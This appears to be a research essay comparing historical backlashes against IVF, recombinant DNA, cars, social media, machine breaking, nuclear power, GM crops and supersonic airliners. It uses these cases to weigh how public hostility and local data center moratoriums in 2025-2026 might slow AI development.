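The US government's restriction on IVF research outlasted most of the opposition to IVF. In 1975, the Department of Health, Education, and Welfare ruled that it would not fund any such research until an ethics board had reviewed it. The department didn't appoint a board for two years, a delay the Ethics Advisory Board later called a de facto moratorium. In 1979, the board found the research ethically acceptable under certain conditions. The department never acted on the finding and let the board lapse in 1980, which left no board to do the required reviews. Congress removed the review requirement in 1993, but since 1996 it has barred federal money for research that creates or destroys human embryos.

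This is good evidence that early restraints can last even when most people like the technology, but poor evidence that they achieve much. Private clinics went ahead, and the first American IVF baby was born in 1981. Some witnesses had urged the board to support federal funding because federal rules would come with the money, and Weber credits Henig with the point that society has less control over privately funded technology. A restriction on public money would do even less to slow AI, since private companies already pay for most frontier development.

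By 2024 IVF also had defenders who could get a law passed quickly. That February, the Alabama Supreme Court ruled that embryos counted as children under state law, and IVF providers in the state stopped offering treatment for fear of liability. Within weeks, according to Gallup, the state passed a law protecting them from prosecution. Alabama's politics are unfriendly to destroying embryos, so the speed of the reversal suggests how hard it had become to take IVF away.

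In 1990, twelve years after the birth of Louise Brown, the first IVF baby, Britain created an authority to license fertility clinics and embryo research, and limited research on embryos to their first 14 days. Thousands of families had benefited from IVF by then, and Parliament could still regulate it strictly because hardly anyone thought licensing would take it away.

### Recombinant DNA

Recombinant DNA is DNA that scientists have joined from different organisms. In the early 1970s they learned to put such DNA into bacteria, which copied it as they multiplied. Some researchers worried that a bacterium carrying, say, a gene from a tumor virus might escape and infect people. In July 1974 a group led by the biochemist Paul Berg publicly asked colleagues to postpone the experiments that seemed most dangerous.

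About 150 people, most of them scientists, met at Asilomar in California in February 1975 to decide how to resume recombinant DNA research. They agreed to match precautions to the estimated risk, use weakened bacteria that could hardly survive outside a laboratory, and put off the most dangerous experiments. The US National Institutes of Health (NIH), which funded much of the research, turned these ideas into detailed guidelines in 1976.

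That didn't satisfy everyone in Cambridge, Massachusetts, where Harvard planned a laboratory for moderately risky experiments. Mayor Alfred Vellucci held public hearings, and in July 1976 the city council imposed a moratorium on such work. It appointed a panel of residents, none of whom did the research, to study the matter. After months of meetings, the panel recommended letting the experiments go ahead with safeguards somewhat stricter than the NIH's. The council agreed in February 1977, ending the moratorium after about seven months.

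The NIH began to relax its rules on recombinant DNA research substantially in 1978, as no serious accident occurred and evidence grew that the usual laboratory bacteria did not thrive in the human gut. Human insulin from engineered bacteria, the first drug made with recombinant DNA, won US approval in October 1982, too late to explain why the rules loosened. The prospect of insulin may have helped, since scientists first made it in bacteria in 1978 and lobbied hard against stricter laws, but the main fear had already receded for other reasons.

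Early caution may have helped win acceptance in Cambridge. Residents had seen people like themselves question the experts and set conditions, and companies could plan around a clear local rule. The city later became one of the world's main centers of biotechnology, but Harvard and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology would have attracted companies anyway. We can't tell what the moratorium added, because no comparable city let the work proceed without restrictions and then suffered a revolt. Genetically modified crops had the same cautious beginnings but met fierce opposition in Europe, which suggests that early caution isn't enough to secure acceptance.

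Genetically engineered insulin did not make Americans fond of genetic engineering. Most patients had already been injecting insulin from pigs and cattle, so the new product changed their lives less than the first insulin had changed patients' lives in the 1920s. Many other people never noticed the new product. Agres's *U.S. Doesn't Know Beans About Genes* describes a survey from the late 1980s in which 39 percent of American adults had not heard of genetic engineering. BioWorld reported a Harris poll from around the release of *Jurassic Park* in 1993, in which adults said by 57 to 34 percent that the risks of genetic engineering outweighed the benefits. Sixty percent thought it at least somewhat likely that engineered animals, plants or bacteria would seriously threaten human life or the environment.

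The poll also included questions about the film, in which engineered dinosaurs kill several people, and it covered far more than medicine. Even so, it shows that early restrictions on a technology can end without the public coming to like it much. People accepted the insulin, or didn't know how it was made, but still feared genetic engineering.

Recombinant DNA resembles frontier AI development more closely than IVF does, because scientists limited laboratory work before there was a product to sell. The limits were easy to lift because the feared accidents didn't happen and experiments made them look less likely. If research on more capable AI models revealed worse dangers, the same early caution and later review would lead to tighter rules.

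### The motor car

Cars killed about 200,000 people in the United States during the 1920s. Many were pedestrians, including a large number of children who had been walking or playing in the street. In *Fighting Traffic* (2008), the historian Peter Norton describes how cities held parades and put up monuments for the dead, while newspaper cartoons showed the car as a killer. Most people then thought streets were for everyone, and many blamed the driver when a car hit a child.

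In 1923, about 42,000 people in Cincinnati signed a petition for a local law requiring every car to have a governor, a device that would stop it from going faster than 25 miles an hour. Car dealers and motorists' groups campaigned hard against the measure, and voters rejected it by a wide margin.

The industry had seen that a city might come close to limiting what a car could do. Norton argues that car makers, dealers and auto clubs then set out to change what people thought streets were for. They popularized "jaywalker" as an insult for people who crossed wherever they liked; a "jay" was an ignorant country person. An industry association offered newspapers free articles about local accidents, and these tended to blame pedestrians. Auto clubs sponsored safety lessons that taught children to stay out of the road.

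Los Angeles adopted a traffic code in 1925 that largely confined pedestrians to crosswalks, and a national model code in 1928 encouraged other cities to do the same. Within a few years, walking into the street went from an ordinary right to an offense in many places.

Cars were also becoming useful to more people. The number registered in the United States grew from about 8 million in 1920 to about 23 million in 1929, and every new owner had a reason to oppose a device that would slow the car down. The industry's campaign was therefore aimed at a public that also benefited from cars. But as anger and the demand to keep cars slow faded, annual crash deaths rose from about 12,000 in 1920 to more than 30,000 in 1930, even though driving became safer per mile.

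Norton relies on newspapers, petitions and the records of organizations, because national opinion polls did not exist until the 1930s. He can show which side won and how it operated, but not what share of the public had changed its mind. The Cincinnati vote is especially hard to read as a measure of public opinion. The petition suggests strong support for limits, but the result suggests that opponents were already more numerous, or better organized, before the industry's national campaign was under way.

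The history of the car is better evidence that the interests behind a technology become harder to overrule than that people become less hostile to it. Dealers had money and a clear stake in the vote, while the grieving parents of children killed by cars had few organizations. Cars also resemble AI, and differ from IVF, in how much they affect people who don't use them. Someone who disapproves of IVF can usually ignore it, but someone who never buys a car still faces traffic when crossing the road, and a worker who never uses a chatbot may still lose a job to one.

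Even so, another chance to regulate cars came in 1966. After Ralph Nader's book *Unsafe at Any Speed* accused manufacturers of neglecting safety, Congress gave the federal government power to set safety standards for new vehicles. Most American families owned a car by then, and many presumably wanted a safer one. The new standards led to better seat belts, brakes and steering columns, but they didn't restore the use of the street that pedestrians had lost to cars.

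### Social media

People do not always warm to the technologies they use, and social media is an example. The Pew Research Center found that the share of American adults using at least one social media site rose from 5 percent in 2005 to 72 percent in 2021. In a July 2020 Pew survey, 64 percent of respondents said social media was having a mostly negative effect on the way things were going in the country, while 10 percent said the effect was mostly positive.

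Pew didn't ask that question in social media's early years, so the best evidence of a decline comes from related questions. The share of Americans who thought technology companies had a positive effect on the country fell from 71 percent in 2015 to 50 percent in 2019. Opinion among teenagers, most of whom had never known life without social media, worsened later. The share who told Pew that it had a mostly negative effect on people their age rose from 32 percent in 2022 to 48 percent in 2024. That year, only 14 percent of teenagers thought it had a mostly negative effect on themselves.

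As with AI, using social media didn't reliably show that people approved of it, since they might have stayed because their friends were there or because leaving was hard. The teenagers' answers also resemble those of Americans asked about AI, who are gloomier about its effects on society than on their own lives. We can't conclude that using social media turned people against it, because those years also brought scandals over privacy and election interference, and growing alarm about young people's mental health.

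Souring opinion had political effects long after social media was adopted. In December 2025 Australia began requiring large platforms to keep children under 16 from holding accounts. It did so when social media was about as widespread as it could get, and against some of the world's richest companies. Barber told the Ethics Advisory Board in the 1970s that public scandals often make reform possible, citing thalidomide, a drug that caused severe birth defects and prompted stricter American drug laws. Rules that were not possible early on can become possible once a harm is visible.

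In 1996, before today's platforms existed, the US Congress passed Section 230, which shields websites from most lawsuits over what their users post. It helped the platforms grow, and they have defended it ever since. Early decisions can last, as Pierson's work on policy feedback would suggest, and this applies to permissive laws as much as restrictive ones. Section 230 is a better argument for early AI rules than the story of IVF, because an industry can use a period of goodwill to secure protections that later hostility can't easily remove.

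### Why the choice of cases matters

Bailey presents IVF as one instance of a general rule. Reason also covers contraception and artificial insemination, which churches and officials once condemned and most people came to accept. Examples chosen from technologies in everyday use will mostly be successes like these, because societies tend to get rid of technologies that people don't come to accept or at least tolerate. Leaded gasoline and asbestos were useful for decades before governments restricted them, and more than 40 percent of American adults smoked in the mid-1960s, before decades of restrictions on cigarettes. Nuclear power has supplied electricity since the 1950s and still divides the public.

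A fair test would start with every technology that alarmed people at a given time, whatever became of it later, and track answers to the same questions about each for decades. Nobody seems to have done this, so the proportion of these technologies that people come to like is unknown and can't be estimated from a handful of famous cases.

These cases can rule out some strong versions of the idea that hostility fades once a technology proves useful. Benefits don't reliably make people friendlier to a technology, as social media shows, and opposition can weaken before the benefits arrive, as it did with recombinant DNA. There is stronger evidence that a technology becomes harder to restrict as more people have something to lose. Voters sided with Cincinnati's motorists, and lawmakers sided with Alabama's IVF patients. Yet Britain regulated IVF, Congress regulated cars and Australia restricted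 social media after each had spread widely. Those governments mostly set conditions on technologies that people kept using.

This suggests that the deadline for a backlash against AI depends on its goal. A town that wants to keep out a data center, or a movement that wants to stop companies from training more capable models, has good reason to act before many people and businesses depend on the result. Someone who wants safety tests may have longer, since even people who had ridden in driverless cars still wanted oversight. The exception is a danger that could do irreversible harm the first time it appears. Americans could wait until 1966 for better car safety laws because the country could still learn from each crash, however terrible.

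## When has public resistance slowed a technology, and by how much?

Cincinnati's voters sided with the motor car, but opponents of some other technologies got much of what they wanted. The European Union approved no new genetically modified crops for more than five years, and the United States gave up building a supersonic airliner. The public's role in these outcomes is harder to measure. Unpopular technologies are often expensive too, so outsiders can't easily tell whether a company cancelled a project because of its cost or because of protests.

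### Machine breaking in England

In 1811, textile workers in Nottinghamshire began smashing the knitting frames that some employers used to make cheap, inferior stockings. They claimed to follow a General Ludd, who almost certainly never existed. The movement spread to Lancashire, where Luddites attacked power looms, and to Yorkshire, where croppers, skilled workers who trimmed the surface of woolen cloth, attacked machines that did their job. Magistrates had great trouble finding witnesses, probably because many neighbors sympathized with the Luddites or feared them.

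The state sided with the employers and sent about 12,000 soldiers to the affected counties. Parliament made frame breaking punishable by death in 1812, and the authorities in York hanged 17 men the following January. Some Nottinghamshire employers raised wages for a while, but in Yorkshire the machines kept spreading. According to figures quoted in the historian E. P. Thompson's *The Making of the English Working Class* (1963), the county had 100 machine-driven shears in 1806 and 1,462 in 1817. By then about a third of the croppers had no work at all.

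Farm laborers may have had more success in 1830. Threshing, or beating grain loose from its husks, had provided up to half of a laborer's winter income, but a horse-powered machine let one worker do the work of five. That August, laborers in Kent began burning barns and wrecking machines in the Captain Swing riots, named after another imaginary leader. More than 3,000 incidents followed across 45 counties.

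Caprettini and Voth (2020), in *Rage against the Machines*, tested whether threshing machines helped cause the riots. They located machines using advertisements in 60 regional newspapers and agricultural surveys, then compared the locations with records of unrest in 9,674 parishes. Riots broke out in 13.6 percent of parishes with no known machine and 26.1 percent of those with one.

That comparison could mislead, because farmers may have avoided buying machines where they expected trouble. The economists therefore used soil type, which affected who bought a machine but had no other obvious connection to rioting. Early threshing machines were profitable only for wheat, which English farmers seldom grew on heavy clay. Clay parishes had about half as many machines as parishes without clay. They also had fewer riots in 1830, though unrest had been no less common there before the machines arrived.

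By this method, each extra machine led to about 6.5 more riots, which seems far too many when the average parish had 0.3 riots. The estimate is high partly because the records missed most of the machines. Rioters attacked threshing machines in 320 parishes, but only 36 of those had published advertisements for them, so each machine in the data probably represents several.

The riots had other causes besides the machines. The harvest had been poor, and landowners had fenced off common land where laborers once kept animals. In an interview with the American Economic Association, Voth compared the riots to a wildfire, saying that someone will always throw a match but the forest has to be dry. The link between machines and riots was only a third as strong near manufacturing towns, where laborers could find other work.

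This evidence shows that machines caused riots, but not that the riots slowed the machines' adoption. In *Captain Swing* (1969), the historians Eric Hobsbawm and George Rudé concluded that they did. They found that threshing machines did not return on the old scale, and judged the laborers the most effective machine breakers of the century. Cheap labor may also explain some of the delay. Farmers paid local taxes to support the unemployed, so a machine that put their neighbors out of work saved them less than it seemed to. Some farmers took their own machines apart before anyone attacked them.

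The Oxford economist Carl Benedikt Frey argues in *The Technology Trap* (2019) that workers have stopped machines mainly when rulers took their side. Before the Industrial Revolution, rulers often did, because they feared unrest and relied on the guilds. Elizabeth I reportedly refused a patent for the first knitting frame because it would make beggars of her subjects. By the Luddites' time, merchants and manufacturers had more influence over the British government, and ministers worried about foreign competition. After riots against cotton machinery in 1779, Lancashire magistrates resolved that destroying the machines would only send them to another country. In 2026, Trump used much the same argument against slowing AI.

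Frey's account fits the Luddites well but the Swing riots less well. The government also suppressed the Swing riots, and its courts passed 252 death sentences, of which 19 were carried out, yet farmers were apparently slow to bring the threshing machines back. This may be because they had less to lose than the mill owners. A Yorkshire mill owner who gave up his machines risked losing his business to a rival, while a Kent farmer could go back to hiring men with flails at little extra cost.

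### Nuclear power

People who expect an accident to stop AI often point to nuclear power. The forum post *Yes, AI research will be substantially curtailed if a lab causes a major disaster* argues that after the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in March 1979, which killed nobody, activists won rules so strict that building American reactors no longer made economic sense.

Public opinion had started to change before the Three Mile Island accident. Resources' *Public Opinion and Nuclear Power Before and After Three Mile Island* reports that Americans opposed a nuclear plant in their community by 56 to 35 percent in an October 1978 Harris poll, a sharp reversal of earlier results. When other pollsters repeated the question just after the accident, the answers had hardly changed. HuffPost's *Energy Solution or Accident Waiting to Happen* reports another poll in which 42 percent said the accident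 had made them less inclined to support nuclear power, and the same share said it had not affected their opinion. Only 23 percent wanted all the plants closed.

Analysts disagree about how much the April 1986 explosion at Chernobyl, in Soviet Ukraine, increased opposition to nuclear power. Gallup links a sharp rise in local opposition between 1976 and 1986 to both Chernobyl and the earlier accident at Three Mile Island. But Eugene Rosa, a sociologist who studied 26 years of polls on building new plants, found that Chernobyl had little effect. He told IEEE Spectrum, in *Pragmatic Concerns Fuel Nuclear Support*, that opposition grew most in the early 1980s, during the buildup of nuclear weapons in Europe. If he is right, some of the hostility to reactors came from fear of war.

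The industry was also in trouble before the accidents. In a blog post on whether Three Mile Island was to blame for the decline, Jonathan Koomey and Nate Hultman (2011) found that about 40 percent of reactor cancellations came before 1979. The last order came in 1978, and utilities canceled every reactor they had ordered after 1973.

Koomey and Hultman put more weight on slower growth in demand. American electricity use had been growing by about 7 percent a year, doubling every decade, but after the oil shocks of the 1970s it grew by about 3 percent. Utilities like to have 15 to 20 percent more capacity than peak demand requires, and by 1975 they had 35 percent more. Interest rates then rose to about 20 percent, which is ruinous for a project that takes a decade to build on borrowed money. Builders had also started many reactors with as little as a tenth of the design finished.

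This is a strong case against blaming one accident, but it doesn't rule out public opposition, which began years earlier. Cost and opposition are also not entirely separate causes. *The Subnational Political Economy of Power Plants* (2020) found that nuclear plants cost more to build in states with more environmentalist politics, while coal plants, which many environmentalists preferred at the time, did not. If the cause were higher wages or stricter building codes in those states, coal plants should have cost more there too. The result is only suggestive, but it fits the tactics available to opponents, who could object at hearings and press regulators to change the requirements while a plant was half built.

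Makarin, Qian and Wang (2024), in *The Political Economic Determinants of Nuclear Power*, give the most detailed estimate of Chernobyl's effect on the growth of nuclear power. They compared the yearly growth in the number of working reactors before and after 1986 in the 34 countries that have had one. In the 15 democracies, growth fell by 0.7 to 1.2 reactors per country per year, depending on which other factors they accounted for. Across all 15, that is about 10 to 18 fewer additional reactors each year. In the other countries, growth fell by at most 0.3 reactors per country per year.

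Fossil-fuel interests appear to have used the public's fear of nuclear power after Chernobyl. Before the accident, donations from those interests had not made members of the US Congress less likely to vote for nuclear power. Afterward, members who received more of these donations cast more anti-nuclear votes, especially when the vote was close. In Britain, members of Parliament sponsored by mining unions became much more likely to speak against nuclear power. They did not speak more about other questions of public safety, so a general concern for safety probably doesn't explain the change.

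The estimate probably overstates Chernobyl's effect, though. A reactor that started up in 1986 had been ordered in the 1970s, and the United States, which had 90 of the democracies' 294 reactors in 1985, had stopped ordering them by 1979. Its total would have leveled off by about 1990 even without the accident. An earlier abstract of the research, *The Political Economic Effect of Chernobyl on Nuclear Energy Investment* (Qian, 2023), attributes the slowdown to longer construction delays in democracies. This partly answers the objection, because public fear can prolong delays long after the last order, but the collapse in American orders still needs another explanation.

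Countries that turned away from nuclear power burned more coal and gas instead. Makarin and colleagues estimate that the resulting air pollution has caused the loss of 318 million years of life worldwide since 1986, though they warn against taking the number literally and could not put a value on the accidents that a smaller industry avoided. They also found that utilities kept old reactors running past their planned retirement to meet demand, and that such reactors have more accidents. Poberejsky and Gex (2024) attribute 2.3 million premature deaths to Three Mile Island, but they assume that nuclear power could otherwise have displaced fossil fuels, which is generous given the cancellations of the 1970s.

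Opposition to nuclear power had its clearest effects where people could vote on it. Italians voted against it in a 1987 referendum, and the country had closed its last reactors by 1990. *The Electoral Consequences of Nuclear Fallout* (Mehic, 2020) compared Swedish towns that received different amounts of radioactive fallout from Chernobyl and found that voters in the more contaminated ones were more likely to choose the anti-nuclear Greens. After a 1980 referendum, Sweden planned to close every reactor by 2010, but half of its 12 reactors still run. Ukraine, where the accident happened, evidently found it too hard to do without reactors. It gets more than half of its electricity from nuclear power, according to the Kennan Institute, an American center for research on the region.

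A reader of the forum post raised another objection to the comparison with AI. Protest and regulation hindered civilian nuclear reactors, but governments kept building nuclear weapons. A backlash against AI might likewise keep ordinary people from using it while laboratories kept developing it, perhaps with military money.

Americans have since become more supportive of nuclear power, though slowly and unevenly. Pew Research Center's *Support for expanding nuclear power is up in both parties since 2020* (2025) reports that 59 percent favor building more plants, up from 43 percent five years earlier. In Gallup's *Nuclear Energy Support Near Record High in U.S.* (2025), 61 percent favored nuclear energy, one point below the record. The Los Angeles Times' *U.S. Is Increasingly Ambivalent Toward Nuclear Power, Poll Says* (1999) reported that 45 percent supported nuclear energy, 10 points fewer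 than a decade before, even though 60 percent thought plants had become safer.

Few new reactors have followed. The United States had 111 in 1990 and 94 when Pew published its figures, after a decade in which three opened and eight closed. Reactors take so long to build that the latest change in opinion could not have produced many yet, but public support can't remove the obstacle of cost. Makarin and colleagues note that the expected price of two reactors in Georgia rose from $14 billion to $23 billion during construction. Gallup's *Less Support in U.S. for Solar, Wind Energy; More for Nuclear* (2026) found that Americans still oppose having a nuclear plant in their area by 53 to 45 percent, a smaller gap than the 63 to 34 percent in 2001. A larger share, seven in ten, would oppose an AI data center in their area, according to another Gallup poll.

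### Genetically modified crops

Genetically modified (GM) crops, whose DNA scientists have altered in a laboratory, reached Europe at a bad time. British ministers had insisted for years that beef was safe despite mad cow disease, but in March 1996 they admitted that the disease had probably spread to people. American GM soybeans began arriving that autumn. As newspapers campaigned against "Frankenstein food", supermarkets promised to remove GM ingredients from their own brands because worried customers could easily shop elsewhere.

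Governments followed, and the European Union approved no new GM crop between October 1998 and May 2004. Several member states created this moratorium without a law, by declaring that they would block approvals until the EU had stricter rules on labeling and tracing. The United States, Canada and Argentina complained to the World Trade Organization, which ruled in 2006 that the EU had caused undue delay.

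Approvals had resumed by then, but planting never became widespread. European farmers still grow only one GM crop commercially, an insect-resistant maize, nearly all of it in Spain and Portugal. Since 2015 EU countries have been able to ban cultivation on their own territory, and more than half have done so. Elsewhere, farmers planted about 190 million hectares of GM crops in 2019, and Europe imports large amounts of GM soybeans for animal feed. European resistance therefore nearly stopped the technology on European farms but slowed it much less worldwide.

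Commercial interests may explain part of this. The economists Gregory Graff and David Zilberman pointed out that American companies led in GM seeds, while European companies sold many of the pesticides that the seeds would replace. European industry therefore had less reason than American industry to fight for the crops. That could explain why it defended them weakly, but hardly why shoppers were so hostile.

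Shoppers had little to gain from GM food, which probably prolonged the hostility to it. A soybean that tolerates weedkiller saves a farmer work, but the oil made from it looks and tastes the same. In a 2010 Eurobarometer, the EU's regular opinion survey, opponents of GM food outnumbered supporters by about three to one, and people who saw no benefit in it were among the most opposed. Europeans accepted insulin from engineered bacteria with far less opposition.

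British sales of GM tomato paste complicate the explanation. From 1996 two supermarket chains sold the paste, clearly labeled and cheaper by weight than the ordinary kind. Shoppers bought about 1.8 million cans, and for a time it outsold ordinary paste. In 1998 a scientist claimed on television that GM potatoes had harmed rats, setting off a new scare. Sales collapsed, and the shops withdrew the paste. The visible benefit of a lower price was enough to win customers over, but the saving was small and easy to give up.

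Concern about GM food may have faded since. In a 2010 EU survey, 66 percent of people said they were worried about it. In 2019, 27 percent of those who knew about GM ingredients picked them as a worry about food. The 2010 survey asked people to rate each worry, while the 2019 survey asked them to choose a few from a list, so the real fall was probably smaller. European shoppers had still received no obvious benefit from GM food, so if concern did fall, something else caused it.

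The largest estimates of harm from the resistance concern Golden Rice, which was engineered to contain beta-carotene, which the body turns into vitamin A. A lack of vitamin A blinds and kills many children in poor countries. The inventors announced the rice in 2000. Farmers first grew it outside trials more than twenty years later, in the Philippines, where a court halted cultivation in 2024.

Justus Wesseler and David Zilberman estimated in 2014 that India had lost about 1.4 million years of life over the previous decade because of the delay in introducing Golden Rice. They calculated that waiting made sense only if the government valued the rice's drawbacks at $199 million or more a year, and they treated that sum as a measure of the opposition's power.

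The estimate of 1.4 million lost years of life assumes that golden rice was ready to plant in the early 2000s, which Glenn Davis Stone and Dominic Glover disputed in 2016. The first version contained too little beta-carotene to do much good, and breeders later had trouble producing plants that yielded as much as the varieties farmers already grew. Protesters destroyed a trial plot in the Philippines in 2013, but Stone and Glover argued that disappointing yields would have delayed the crop anyway. Supporters of the rice reply that hostile regulation made every round of breeding slower and more expensive. Both can be true, in which case opposition caused some of the lost years, but nobody knows what share.

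### The supersonic airliner

An aircraft that flies faster than sound creates a shock wave that people on the ground hear as a boom. Before paying for a supersonic airliner, the US government wanted to know whether the public would put up with the booms. From February to July 1964, military jets produced eight booms a day over Oklahoma City, 1,253 in all, while researchers repeatedly interviewed about 3,000 residents.

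The share of residents who thought they could learn to live with the booms fell from about 90 percent at the start to 73 percent by the end. Thousands complained, many about cracked plaster or broken windows. Officials could still call 73 percent acceptance a success, but it also meant that a national network of such flights might anger tens of millions of people.

Opponents of supersonic airliners organized nationally in 1967 as the Citizens League Against the Sonic Boom. Boeing's airliner was vulnerable because the government was paying most of its development cost and needed new money from Congress every year. Environmental groups joined the campaign, and in March 1971 the Senate voted 51 to 46 against further funding. Boeing canceled the aircraft. Two years later the government banned civilian supersonic flight over land.

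The project might have failed for economic reasons anyway. Several prominent economists thought it would never repay its costs, and many senators objected to subsidizing fast travel for the rich. Britain and France kept funding their own supersonic airliner, Concorde, but only their national airlines operated a fleet of them. Concorde burned a lot of fuel per passenger, and the price of oil rose steeply before it entered service in 1976.

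But Concorde's failure was partly linked to the protests. Governments banned supersonic flight over land because people hated the noise, and those bans cut Concorde off from routes such as New York to Los Angeles. Most likely, resistance ended the American program a few years before its finances would have, and the U.S. ban then discouraged anyone from trying again. In June 2025, after more than 50 years, President Trump ordered regulators to repeal the ban, partly because engineers now think they can make the boom much quieter.

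### Technologies that people chose not to pursue

AI Impacts, a group that researches the future of AI, has looked for technologies that people held back from despite large potential gains. Its researcher Jeffrey Heninger studied nuclear power, solar geoengineering and human challenge trials. Solar geoengineering would cool the planet by reflecting sunlight, such as by spreading particles high in the atmosphere. In a challenge trial, researchers deliberately infect volunteers to test a vaccine quickly.

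In these cases, restraint came from law and from shared ideas of what respectable people do. A drug company that secretly infected volunteers during the Covid pandemic would have been fined and would also have lost the trust of doctors and regulators. Scientists have particular influence over such norms when a technology is new and the public knows little about it. Researchers avoided geoengineering for years until a few prominent scientists made it acceptable to discuss.

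Blocking a technology's use can also slow its improvement. If each doubling in the number of reactors built made the next one 20 percent cheaper, a reactor would cost about 51 percent of the original price after three doublings (0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8). If protests allowed only one doubling, it would cost 80 percent of the original price, about 56 percent more than after three, and opponents could then truthfully say that nuclear power is too expensive.

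Building more reactors does not always lower their cost. France built dozens and, as Koomey and Hultman note, its costs rose anyway. Limiting deployment would also slow learning less at AI laboratories, which can learn a good deal from models they never release.

A serious limitation of Heninger's cases is that it's often unclear who had a strong incentive to develop the technology. Replacing coal with nuclear power would have spared many people from lung disease, but a utility can't charge them for cleaner air. If nobody could have made much money from a technology, leaving it alone took little restraint. AI companies expect to keep a large share of the gains from better models, and governments expect military advantages, so restraint would be considerably harder. AI Impacts also looked specifically for cases of restraint, so its findings can show that restraint is possible but not how often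 it happens.

### What made resistance work

| Technology | Few places to block it? | Needed public money? | How long the slowdown lasted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yorkshire cloth-finishing machines | No | No | Hardly at all |
| Threshing machines | No | No | Unmeasured, though Hobsbawm and Rudé thought fewer machines returned |
| Nuclear power in the US | Yes | Partly | More than 40 years, for several reasons |
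| GM crops in the EU | Yes, one approval system | No | Over 5 years for approvals, over 25 for most planting |
| US supersonic airliner | Yes | Yes | More than 50 years |

Opponents were most successful where a few decisions could block a technology. A reactor needs a license and a site, and a European seed company needs EU approval. The Luddites had to find and smash machines workshop by workshop, and employers could replace the machines. A legislature can also stop a publicly funded project by not voting to fund it, but the campaign against GM crops succeeded without that leverage.

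People could also do without each of these technologies. Coal plants supplied electricity, ordinary jets crossed the Atlantic, and supermarkets stayed full. But resistance could fail even when a substitute existed, as it did for the croppers, whose shears were a perfectly good substitute for the machines. It mattered more whether a person or company that gave up the new technology would lose out to someone who didn't. European farmers mostly competed with neighbors under the same planting restrictions, while a mill owner without machines faced rivals who had them.

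The limits lasted longest where they came before a technology had many users. No large group of European farmers had GM crops to lose, and no American airline had built its business on supersonic flights. Nuclear power was already in use when opinion turned against it, and the public mostly wanted to stop new plants while keeping the old ones. GM crops and supersonic flight are better evidence for the early-backlash argument than IVF or recombinant DNA, because early limits seem to have prevented the growth of groups that would have defended them. But a lasting limit isn't necessarily a wise one, since a rule may survive for decades because hardly anyone knows what they are missing.

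Frontier AI development has some of the features that made resistance effective. It depends on a small number of companies and very large data centers, and most users could manage with the models they already have. But it relies mainly on private money, and much like the Yorkshire mill owners, each company and government behind it expects to lose if it stops while the others continue. If opponents win in one country, the work may move to another, as the Lancashire magistrates predicted.

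## Is hostility to AI already limiting how fast it is built and used?

Geoffrey Miller, the psychologist who expected public disgust to slow AI more than a moratorium could, argued in 2023 that an angry public could deprive AI researchers of talent, funding, suppliers and legal permission. This could happen only after AI had hurt or outraged many people, for example by taking their jobs, and the public had come to see AI research as evil. Researchers would then leave a career that embarrassed their families. Investors would avoid AI as some avoid tobacco, and landlords, banks and chip sellers would refuse to do business with the laboratories. Strict laws would become possible once most people thought the work was wrong.

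Events in 2025 and 2026 look almost like the reverse of what Miller expected. Stigma has done the industry little measurable harm, while voters and local officials have used ordinary planning powers to stop projects worth many billions of dollars. Miller may still be right, because his forecast runs to 2043 and he thought job losses might take as long as two decades to provoke a backlash.

### Talent, money and suppliers

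Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, warning that AI could cause human extinction and that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI was acting responsibly, according to the Center for AI Safety's newsletter *AISN #81* (2026). David Robinson, who had led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, quit soon after and called the company's culture "broken", according to Digital Market Reports' *OpenAI Safety Report Leader Resigns* (2026). Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of the methods behind modern AI, then published *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies* (2026).

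These departures don't match Miller's prediction. Coxon and Robinson objected to how their employers behaved, and neither seems to have left because of public disapproval. Public attention to AI's dangers surged after Coxon resigned, so Coxon probably influenced the public more than the reverse. Resignations like these also might not slow frontier development much. If the people who leave are mostly those who worry about safety, a laboratory could become less careful without slowing down.

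A larger number of young people are avoiding the field altogether. Business Standard's *Student enrolment in US computer science programmes falls as AI takes jobs* (2026) reports that undergraduate enrollment in computer and information science fell by more than 12 percent in fall 2026. Graduate programs have lost 27 percent of their students in two years. News coverage links the decline to the loss of entry-level programming jobs. A student who avoids programming because AI may soon do it expects the technology to succeed, which is nearly the opposite of rejecting it as evil. Any effect on frontier development would also come late, since this year's missing freshmen would have graduated in about 2030.

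Investors are still funding AI. The largest American technology companies are expected to spend more than $800 billion on data centers and AI in 2026, according to Heatmap's *Data Center Cancellations Top $260 Billion in 2026* (2026). Reuters reported in *Bank of England sees growing financial risks as AI borrowing surges* (2026) that the biggest cloud companies were on track to issue more than $300 billion of bonds during the year. The Bank worried that this debt could spread trouble through the financial system if AI's profits disappointed. That could eventually cut off funding, but the cause would be financial losses rather than public hostility.

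Public anger also reaches investors by raising doubts about whether companies can finish what they have started. Morgan Stanley analysts called it "a binding constraint", particularly on data centers, and the investment bank Jefferies told clients that setbacks to these projects were "sapping confidence", according to Axios' *An AI hate wave is here*. Neither bank suggested that owning AI shares had become shameful. A constraint is usually called binding only if it determines how much gets built. Spending is at record levels, so the evidence shows at most that investment might have been higher if people had liked AI better.

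Suppliers have mostly continued to support the AI buildout. Developers have signed $1 trillion in leases for new data centers, according to *The $10 trillion AI buildout so far isn't stopping* (Davis and Olson, 2026). The software company Oracle did take steps to protect itself from the cost of delays at Project Jupiter, a $165 billion development in New Mexico, but managing that risk is different from refusing to supply. Local opposition contributed to the delays, along with problems over permits and electricity.

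The share of American adults who had used ChatGPT rose by about ten percentage points in the year to February 2026, while concern about AI stayed high. Some people surely refuse to use chatbots on principle, but there is no sign that they are slowing adoption overall.

The suppliers who have refused are towns, which control something that AI companies can't do without: permission to build.

### What towns and states have blocked

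Local governments in the United States passed 173 moratoriums on data centers in June 2026, compared with 8 in June 2025. Davis and Olson found that there were more than 300 by October, and Aton (2026) reported in *Coming to a county near you* that most states had at least one.

On November 3, voters took the restrictive side in 40 of 41 local contests over data centers. Bonatesta (2026), in *Voters favored limiting data center development*, counts 27 approved measures against data centers, including 5 complete bans, 12 partial bans and 3 six-month moratoriums. The other 13 were defeats of measures in favor of data centers, such as 4 that would have rezoned residential land in Wilmington, Ohio, for industry. The one exception was Harwood, North Dakota, where voters rejected a new review requirement. Nine of the 40 results were only advisory, and the other 31 have legal force.

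Ohio alone had 21 of the measures. In several towns there, the ban covers only data centers that use more than 25 megawatts of electricity, according to *Map shows how data center measures fared across 10 states* (Trapnell, 2026). Those bans still cover the AI industry's largest projects, which can use a gigawatt, or 40 times that threshold.

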